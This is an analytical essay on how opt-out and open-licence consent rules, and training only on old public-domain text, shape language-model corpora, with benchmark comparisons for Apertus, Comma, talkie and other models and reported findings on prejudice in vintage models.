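Developers of open models have tried two consent rules on a large scale to decide which text enters a corpus, before filters or post-training change how much it counts. Under an opt-out rule, they use any public text unless someone has refused. Under an open-licence rule, they use only text that someone has released for anyone to copy and change, or that copyright does not cover. The two rules exclude different people's writing, and developers do not ask people who post online for permission under either one.

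### Who can refuse a crawler

A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a plain text file stored on the site. Each entry names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. An asterisk stands for every crawler. A crawler's operator can ignore these requests.

A woman who runs a blog on her own domain can write such a file in a few minutes. If she tells the story of her brother and the diary on a forum instead, only the forum's owner can refuse on her behalf, and the owner may refuse when she would have been glad to contribute. The file covers web addresses, so it has no effect on copies of her post elsewhere.

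Whether a corpus includes a piece of writing can depend very little on the writer, as the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange shows. Its users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit and on the same terms, but by January 2025 the network's robots.txt file disallowed AI crawlers. A developer who follows the opt-out rule therefore drops these posts, while one who follows the open-licence rule can make them one of the largest sources in the corpus.

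### The pages that opt-outs remove

Site owners began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in mid-2023. Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file in force on the day of each visit, so its archive still holds years of articles from newspapers that now refuse crawlers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of applying the newer refusals to the old pages. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that scored highly for educational content, and removed every page whose site refused AI crawlers as of January 2025.

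Honouring the opt-outs removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and technology, or health. When Fan and colleagues sorted the pages with WebOrganizer, the mix of topics and formats had barely changed, except that news and science had lost some of their share and personal blogs had gained some. The FineWeb-Edu filter had already removed much of the personal writing, so the same refusals might have a different effect on a less selective crawl.

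Some of the remaining blogs also contain other people's writing. Fan and colleagues found *New York Times* articles that other sites, including personal blogs, had republished. Documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with the newspaper's pages made up 0.35% of the original corpus and 0.27% of the filtered one, so honouring the newspaper's refusal removed only part of its writing.

To measure the effect on ability, Fan and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Across ten tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the original corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the filtered corpus 42.8%. The third model averaged 42.6%. For its corpus, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens.

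These differences are too small to show that respecting opt-outs helps. With the filtered corpus, five of the ten scores were slightly lower, two were the same and three were higher. One of those three, the Winogrande score, rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, which outweighed the losses. Without Winogrande, the original corpus has the higher average, 41.4% to 41.1%. On SocialIQA, which tests understanding of everyday social situations, the three models scored 40.4%, 41.5% and 40.5%.

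Filtering did weaken some narrower abilities. The model trained on the filtered corpus was worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead language models. Leaving out medical sites that had opted out also lowered scores on questions about biomedical research. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more. It scored 63.0% when the added text included pages from those sites and 61.4% when it did not. Removing the news publishers did not reduce knowledge of political claims or of facts that change over time, probably because other sites repeat what newspapers report.

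Fan and colleagues did not measure values, but Ceron and colleagues' study of OLMo 2's corpus allows a rough estimate of the political effect of opt-outs. If all the leading news outlets among that corpus's largest sites withdrew, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall only from about 2.75 to 2.6. Opt-outs on the scale of January 2025 should hardly change a model's political lean, at least if the lean depends on the overall balance of the text.

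### Apertus

The largest test of opt-outs is Apertus, a family of models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. The larger one was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

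In January 2025, the developers downloaded the robots.txt files of the million English sites and the million non-English sites that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers, they deleted its blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text.

A missing robots.txt file counted as permission. A blogger who took her site down in 2020 no longer has one, so her pages from a 2015 crawl could stay in the corpus, even though deleting a blog is a fairly clear sign that its author no longer wants people to read it. The smallest sites were not on the list of sites checked, so their owners' refusals could also be missed.

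Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried to stop the models from reciting their training text. They excluded about 2% of the tokens from the pretraining loss, which makes it hard for a model to learn a long passage word for word. This protects writers from copying but presumably does little to limit their influence on a model's values, since a model can learn that a commenter condemns cruelty without memorising the comment.

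The table compares the finished assistants' results on several safety tests with those of models whose developers did not apply later refusals to old crawls in this way, or have not published their corpora. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, whether made directly or disguised with tricks known as jailbreaks. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises implied insults to groups of people, and BBQ measures how well it avoids social stereotypes when answering questions.

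| Model | HarmBench, direct (lower is better) | HarmBench, jailbreaks (lower is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | BBQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 16.2 | 39.0 | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1 | 12.0 | 85.1 | 63.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 42.0 | 84.7 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 | 87.4 | 72.0 |

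Apertus resisted jailbreaks less well than OLMo 2 and about as well as Llama. Opt-outs are an unlikely cause, because the developers chose not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks and expected anyone who deployed it to add separate safeguards. Jailbreak scores ranged from 5.0 to 51.2 across the fully open models in their comparison, so post-training and other design choices can easily outweigh the loss of 8% of the English text.

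Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found early representations of persona traits such as evil and sycophancy in a second model, Apertus 8B, so removing the sites that opted out evidently left enough writing for the model to learn these traits. The removal could still have changed which traits the model favours.

Apertus may also have learned indirectly from writers whose sites opted out. For preference training, the developers collected answers from five Llama and Qwen models as well as from Apertus. A reward model built on Llama scored most of the answers, and a Qwen model judged those on controversial subjects. Neither Meta nor Qwen's developer has published its corpus, so these models may have been trained on pages that Apertus's developers removed. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the models they are built on, so any such pages in Llama's training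 data could still influence Apertus through the reward model.

### What open licences leave

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied the open-licence rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collecting eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. All of it was in the public domain or under licences that allow anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. This rule excludes text whose licence forbids commercial use, such as the posts of a blogger who let readers and teachers use them but not companies. They then filtered the collection, repeated the better sources up to six times, and trained two models called Comma.

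| Source | Share of Comma's training mix |
|---|---|
| Research papers and abstracts | 34.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 13.5% |
| Computer code | 13.0% |
| Wikipedia and other wikis | 10.0% |
| Web pages under Creative Commons licences | 8.7% |
| Government documents, court decisions and patents | 8.5% |
| Discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 6.1% |
| Open textbooks and academic books | 2.4% |
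| Old books | 2.1% |
| Chat among users of the Ubuntu operating system | 0.8% |
| Transcribed YouTube videos | 0.5% |
| News | 0.04% |

This corpus still contains casual writing. Stack Exchange, GitHub and the Ubuntu chats make up about 20% of the mix, and most of that is unedited text by individuals. In much of it, though, people are helping one another with technical problems. A model could learn manners from how patient or rude they may be about a software bug, but they rarely have to decide personal questions, such as whether a brother owes his sister an apology. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the collection contains few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sports.

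Part of the reason is that checking licences takes work. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Many notices were misleading, because a notice might cover only a single photograph on the page. So they checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand and kept the 537 whose content was all openly licensed. A small personal blog would seldom be among the 1,000, even if its author had clearly given permission. Large institutions and platforms with one licence for all their text are much easier to include.

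The same kind of rule produces a very different corpus in German. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 154.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. News makes up 47% of it, almost all from historical newspapers, the oldest dating from 1671. Another 35% is cultural material, mostly literature old enough to be out of copyright. Online discussions, from Wikipedia and the readers' comments of an Austrian newspaper, supply about a quarter of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens. A model trained on this corpus would learn mainly from editors and novelists of earlier centuries, while Comma learned mainly from scientists and programmers. Libraries, universities or platforms had already arranged for others to reuse both groups' writing.

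### What an open licence permits

An open licence does not show that the writer who chose it foresaw AI training, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that most such licences cover "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". That wording addresses legal permission better than it addresses the consent of a writer who was not thinking of AI. About half of the Common Pile material with a recorded date is from before 2020.

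Many of these licences also require anyone who reuses the text to credit its author. Developers can give this credit when they redistribute a corpus, but they have no reliable way to tell which authors contributed to a model's answer. A writer who gave permission in return for credit may therefore get none from the model's users.

Public domain text may enter a corpus without anyone having given permission. The Common Pile includes 6.7 million court cases, which discuss the private affairs of people who had little choice about appearing in them. Family quarrels reach the corpus through these cases, but as described by a judge.

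### What Comma can and cannot do

Each Comma model has seven billion parameters. One was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, mostly by repeating the same mix. The table compares them with Meta's first two Llama models, which had about the same size and amount of training but were trained on text regardless of its licence.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1 | Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2 |
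|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, harder questions (ARC-Challenge) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| School science, easier questions (ARC-Easy) | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Continuing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 47.0 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
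| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 59.4 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 50.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 |
| Average | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Comma's higher averages come from the two programming tests. Without them, the first Llama model leads by 59.9 to 58.9 and the second by 62.1 to 60.6. Comma is strong on academic knowledge but clearly weaker on HellaSwag, which tests predicting what happens next in everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues link this weakness to the missing blogs, tutorials and hobby pages, because Wettig and colleagues found that such text matters most for HellaSwag.

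A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Kandpal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. On HellaSwag, the model trained on Comma's mix scored 39.9 and the one trained on FineWeb, a broad web corpus, scored 48.2. On academic knowledge, they scored almost the same, 29.5 and 29.1.

The SocialIQA results are more surprising. Comma did slightly better than either Llama model, although its corpus contains little ordinary personal writing, and the first Comma model scored highest of the six models trained on a trillion tokens. In the smaller experiment, Comma was less than a point behind FineWeb. These results fit Matlin and colleagues' finding that customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums help with this test more than blogs do. They are also some evidence that a model can learn to understand social situations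 without reading many personal stories, though multiple-choice questions are a limited test of that understanding.

Kandpal and colleagues tested only knowledge, reasoning and programming, so their results don't show whether Comma would judge a family quarrel differently from Llama or behave differently as an assistant. A researcher who wanted to find out would have to choose the tests carefully, because the Common Pile includes training exercises from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and from Moral Stories, a dataset about people who follow or break social norms. Comma could score well on either simply because it was trained on the questions.

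### The arithmetic of selective refusal

How much a consent rule changes the balance of a corpus depends on how unevenly it removes text. In an invented example, a corpus has 60 parts edited text and 40 parts casual text. An opt-out removes 20% of the edited text and 1% of the casual text, because publishers run their own sites and most casual writers do not. A licence rule keeps 10% of the edited text and 1% of the casual text.

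| Rule | Edited text | Casual text | Casual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Opt-out | 48 | 39.6 | 45% |
| Open licence | 6 | 0.4 | 6% |

If a rule keeps a fraction kₑ of the edited text and a fraction k꜀ of the casual text, then

casual after / edited after = (casual before / edited before) × (k꜀ / kₑ)

Only the ratio of the two fractions affects the balance. If every kind of writer refused at the same rate, the corpus would shrink but its proportions would stay the same.

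The opt-out row points in the same direction as Fan and colleagues' result, in which the share of news fell and the share of blogs rose. The licence row fits diaries and personal blogs better than forums, since one platform-wide licence can bring in millions of forum posts at once.

A developer could restore the old share of casual writing by repeating the casual texts that are left. If each casual text in the last row appeared ten times, casual writing would again make up 40% of the corpus, but it would all come from the same few people. People who put an open licence on their diaries are probably unusual in other ways too, and repetition would amplify whatever they have in common.

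### What refusal costs

The same arithmetic applies to opinions, which creates a dilemma for people who care about privacy: withdrawing their writing protects their own privacy but can make the corpus less favourable to privacy. Suppose that 30 of every 100 forum posts about diaries treat reading one aloud as a serious betrayal, and 70 treat it as a joke. People who care about privacy are probably more likely to withdraw their writing, so suppose that half of the first group's posts disappear and none of the second group's. The stricter view falls from 30% of the posts to 18%, and the corpus moves from −0.40 to −0.65 on the scale from −1 to 1 that Ceron and colleagues used for stances.

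A single writer who withdraws a thousand posts of 240 tokens each gives up almost no influence, because they make up about four millionths of one per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. The loss becomes noticeable only when many people with similar views withdraw together. That could happen if the large majority who told Loakman and Lin that they opposed training without explicit consent were able to act on it.

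One reply is that influence on a model is no reason to override a refusal. Few people would accept a company reading their letters on the grounds that their views deserve representation, and a writer who was never asked has not agreed to exchange her posts for a tiny influence on how a chatbot talks. This is a strong argument for respecting her choice, but the people who use the model will still get one that learned from a narrower group of writers.

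Withdrawing people's writing may have little effect on a model's values when others share their views, because the model can learn the same norms from what those others write. The loss is greatest when a view appears mainly in the writing of the people who withdraw, as might happen with a religious minority, speakers of a small language or patients with a rare illness.

Collective bargaining would give writers more choices than staying in or leaving. A union, a writers' association or the members of a forum could agree to training on conditions, such as payment, the removal of certain subjects or a guaranteed share of the training mix. Flight attendants objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' archive before Google agreed to leave out medical and disciplinary records, which suggests that organised writers can sometimes obtain better terms, though those terms concerned privacy rather than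 representation. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying even low wages to the people who wrote a pretraining corpus would cost billions of dollars. Most casual writers also have no organisation to bargain for them, and the platform that hosts their posts can make its own deal.

Developers could instead add missing views during post-training, by asking people directly what they want from a model. Apertus is a partial example. Its developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. They then asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each principle. Agreement averaged 97%, excluding neutral answers. The developers used a Qwen model to score possible answers to about 73,000 controversial prompts against the charter, and trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring ones.

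An advantage of this method is that respondents knew what they were being asked about. However, they could only rate principles the developers had already written, and hardly anyone would object to preventing harm or communicating respectfully. Such high agreement does not show that the charter would help with questions that divide Swiss residents. The developers plan to open the charter to wider participation, which could bring in views their first draft missed.

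Evidence from other models suggests that post-training can replace some of what opt-outs remove from a corpus. Bhatia and colleagues changed models' stances on political topics with comparatively little fine-tuning. But Minder and colleagues found that values introduced throughout pretraining carried over better to unfamiliar dilemmas than values added at the end. For example, the charter's article on respecting privacy, which 96% of those with an opinion supported, does not settle whether a brother who read his sister's diary aloud as a joke owes her an apology. To answer that, Apertus still has to rely largely on what it learned from writing about such quarrels that stayed in the corpus.

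## Models trained only on old public-domain text

Apertus was still trained on writing by many living people whose sites had not opted out. Some researchers have trained models on text so old that its copyright has expired. Comma's training mix included a few old books, but these "vintage" models learn only from old text. They are an extreme case of training without living authors' unlicensed work, so if excluding that work affects a model's norms, the effect should be easiest to see in them.

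### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose this cutoff because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States. Most of this writing passed through an editor, a publisher or a court, and an ordinary person's diary could be included only if somebody had printed it.

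Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation. According to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb. The two models did similarly well on basic language and number tasks. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

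Those tests did not cover values, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the twins' moral judgments. The closest comparison is between talkie and GPT-5.5, a commercial OpenAI model.

### Opposite verdicts on contested questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how people imagine the past. They needed moral questions that made sense both in 1930 and today, so they adapted eight from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They rewrote each as an unfinished sentence, such as one about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support the household. The model gave a one-word judgment, then a reason. The researchers sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the most common verdict.

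talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 12 questions. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, premarital sex, same-sex relations and women in high political office. talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. It called hitting a misbehaving child justifiable, though its answers on that question were divided. People who chatted with talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments about particular groups.

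The count of ten overstates how much the models differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues looked for contested topics. They chose the General Social Survey questions from those on which American opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 initial samples, so they made it choose between two sides. GPT-5.5 had also been through a company's full post-training, which may account for some of its verdicts.

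talkie's verdicts are also weak evidence about what people believed in 1930. They matched majority opinion in the oldest available polls on five of the eight Gallup questions, and coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time. Some of the polls date from the 1960s. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the matches as evidence about talkie's voice, not as a test against the opinions of its own era.

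### Modern influence on the chat versions

Yakura and colleagues describe the version of talkie they used as instruction-tuned in one passage and as not instruction-tuned in another. The difference matters because present-day models helped produce talkie's chat version.

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made chat data, which would have taught talkie modern knowledge and modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. Instead, they made their first questions and answers from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Even this step could shift a model's norms, since an etiquette manual consists largely of rules of conduct and represents the people who wrote them.

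Next, they had talkie answer artificial prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained talkie towards the ones judged better. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

A judge that scores only how well an answer follows instructions can still pass on its own norms. Suppose talkie gives two equally clear answers about whether a wife should take a job, and Claude scores the one that sounds fairer to a modern reader slightly higher. Over thousands of such choices, training would make modern-sounding answers more common. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. Nobody has measured how the training affects talkie's values. The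 older norms may partly survive, as base models' preferences did in other experiments. Researchers could test this by asking talkie the same moral questions before and after tuning.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern language out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. In its tuning data, an answer could contain only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for many more passages, which produced 287,860 question-and-answer pairs.

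The better of the two tuned versions won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, another historical model, which its developer had tuned on answers that modern models wrote freely. Strict control over wording therefore did little harm in this test. Modern taste could still have had some influence, because a present-day model rated the answers and helped decide which to keep. That model could have marked down a passage for offending modern readers.

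Text from after the cutoff can also enter the original corpus. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that the library had catalogued under the year of its first volume. talkie has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Researchers can spot such facts easily, but Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after the cutoff are harder to detect. They describe TypewriterLM as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview".

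### Antisemitism in Polish models

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about prejudice in vintage models. Kocur trained three small models on about 6.7 billion tokens of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. About 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. The models only continue text, so Kocur gave them openings to complete.

When Kocur began with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period, the models with 107 million and 349 million parameters both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The larger one imitated a population study and made up contradictory figures for the number of Jews. When the opening was instead "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice.

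The first prompt named the topic in a hostile phrase of the time, so the result shows only that the models can produce antisemitic text. To estimate how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur took 2,577 continuations of document openings that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The larger model mentioned such a group in 320 of them, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations contain prejudice, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 3%. Five modern language models used as judges produced rates that differed by a factor of 6.3, so they did not settle the question.

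Kocur regards the prejudice as evidence that the model learned its sources faithfully, and argues that suppressing it would make the model less useful to historians. But Kocur advises against offering the model to the public without a filter and a clear explanation. The study compares the models with modern Polish ones on vocabulary and spelling but not on prejudice, so it cannot show how much more prejudice a model learns from old periodicals than from the modern web.

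Developers have reported similar problems in other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Text that has been edited or is out of copyright can still contain contempt for other people. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that the books in the Pile scored higher for toxicity than its "social" text.

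### People of the past, or people in print

Even a faithful model of old text might represent only the people who got into print. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test of this, with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Many questions ask for the view of a particular kind of writer. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's book gave Indians much of the credit, while a wrong answer came from a colonial government report that credited Macaulay. Both views are authentic, so a model that only imitates the style of old text could choose either.

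In the first part of the test, Underwood and colleagues checked whether each model gave the historical answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Filling gaps in texts | Writing from a given viewpoint | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, chat version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

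The twin models differ clearly, but perhaps mainly in their familiarity with old prose. Underwood and colleagues explain that a model trained on modern text can score below chance because it assigns a higher probability to any answer in modern style than to an authentic one.

In the second part, the models wrote their own answers. On tasks that required a particular viewpoint or form, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, on a scale where a genuine answer from the period averages about 90. On average, talkie's prose also read as 12.6 years too recent, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra. Underwood and colleagues point out that training only on old text does not guarantee that a model will learn the differences within it. The leading commercial models are instead prone to caricature. For instance, they tend to overuse "thee" and "thou" and may make female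 characters exaggeratedly pious.

Chronologic can therefore test whether a model distinguishes between writers, but not whether it represents people who left no writing. Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. But they acknowledge that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, and that a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test.

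The corpora are more direct evidence of who is missing. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, while the records of the Old Bailey, a London criminal court where many ordinary people testified, make up 0.07%. Almost four-fifths of the Polish text comes from one digital library in Kraków, so that library's choices about what to collect and scan affect the whole corpus.

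Users may still treat such a model as a guide to everyone who lived at the time. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in Britain and the United States how much people of a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. Among those who then talked with talkie, a model trained on surviving print, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among those who talked with GPT-5.5, it fell from 5.54 to 5.39.

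### Five possible causes

If talkie generated an answer excusing a brother who read his sister's diary aloud, the norms of the 1920s would be an obvious explanation. Other possible causes are editors' choices about what to print, the kinds of people who became authors, garbled scans and the model's modest size. The comparisons in the table would help separate these causes.

| Comparison | What differs | What researchers have measured |
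|---|---|---|
| talkie and GPT-5.5 | All five causes, and post-training | Moral verdicts |
| talkie's base version and its twin | Age, editing, authors and scanning | Ability and fit with historical text |
| Scanned and hand-transcribed copies of the same texts | Scanning | Ability |
| Larger and smaller Polish models | Size | Prediction and prejudice in a few samples |
| Old and modern newspapers | Age and scanning, and partly authors | Nothing yet, apparently |
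| Old printed diaries and old newspapers | Editing and authors | Nothing yet, apparently |

Scanning errors can make a model much less capable. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine-read scans achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. When Kocur tried to correct 20 passages by hand, nine were beyond repair, often because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns. Such damage could make a model worse at following an argument and more dependent on stock phrases, but it is unlikely to create a prejudice against Jews.

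Model size may also affect the form prejudice takes. The two Polish models were trained on the same text, but the smaller one produced a crude stereotype and the larger one produced false statistics. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one sample per model.

The wording of a test can also affect its results. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday questions from HellaSwag in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A vintage model might likewise judge the diary story differently if it were written in period English. Researchers comparing the twins' values should therefore ask each question in both old and modern English.

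### Out of copyright, never asked

Expired copyright removes a legal obstacle to training on old text, but it does not show that the writers consented. Copyright ends on a date set by law, regardless of what the writer wanted, and a publisher may have owned it by then. Someone who wrote a newspaper column in 1925 could not have agreed to its use in training a chatbot, and almost nobody who published before 1931 is alive to ask, so these writers rank lowest on consent.

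There is still a reasonable case for using dead writers' work, because training can do them little harm and copyright expires so that others can reuse old writing. These are reasons for going ahead without consent, so a developer who relies on them should not describe the corpus as consensual. These reasons also apply less well to living members of the groups that the old text insults.

The legal status of old text can be uncertain. In the Polish corpus, libraries state that 84% of the scanned text by size is in the public domain, and Kocur did not check the author's date of death for each document. The catalogue names a creator who died in 1956 or later for 915 documents, although most of these are periodical issues that list an editor. The corpus also includes 79 modern translations that are under free licences and not in the public domain.

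Copyright law also determines how old the norms in these texts are. The United States generally protects works from this period for 95 years after publication, so each January another year of writing becomes available. A corpus limited to works whose American copyright had expired would always end about 95 years ago. A model trained on it would learn nothing from later arguments about civil rights, women's equality or online privacy.

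The chat version of talkie does not entirely avoid living writers either, because Claude, whose own training corpus is undisclosed, helped to train it. Outsiders also cannot inspect all of talkie's older sources. In a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped that its developers would later release the base model's training data, since all of it was out of copyright.
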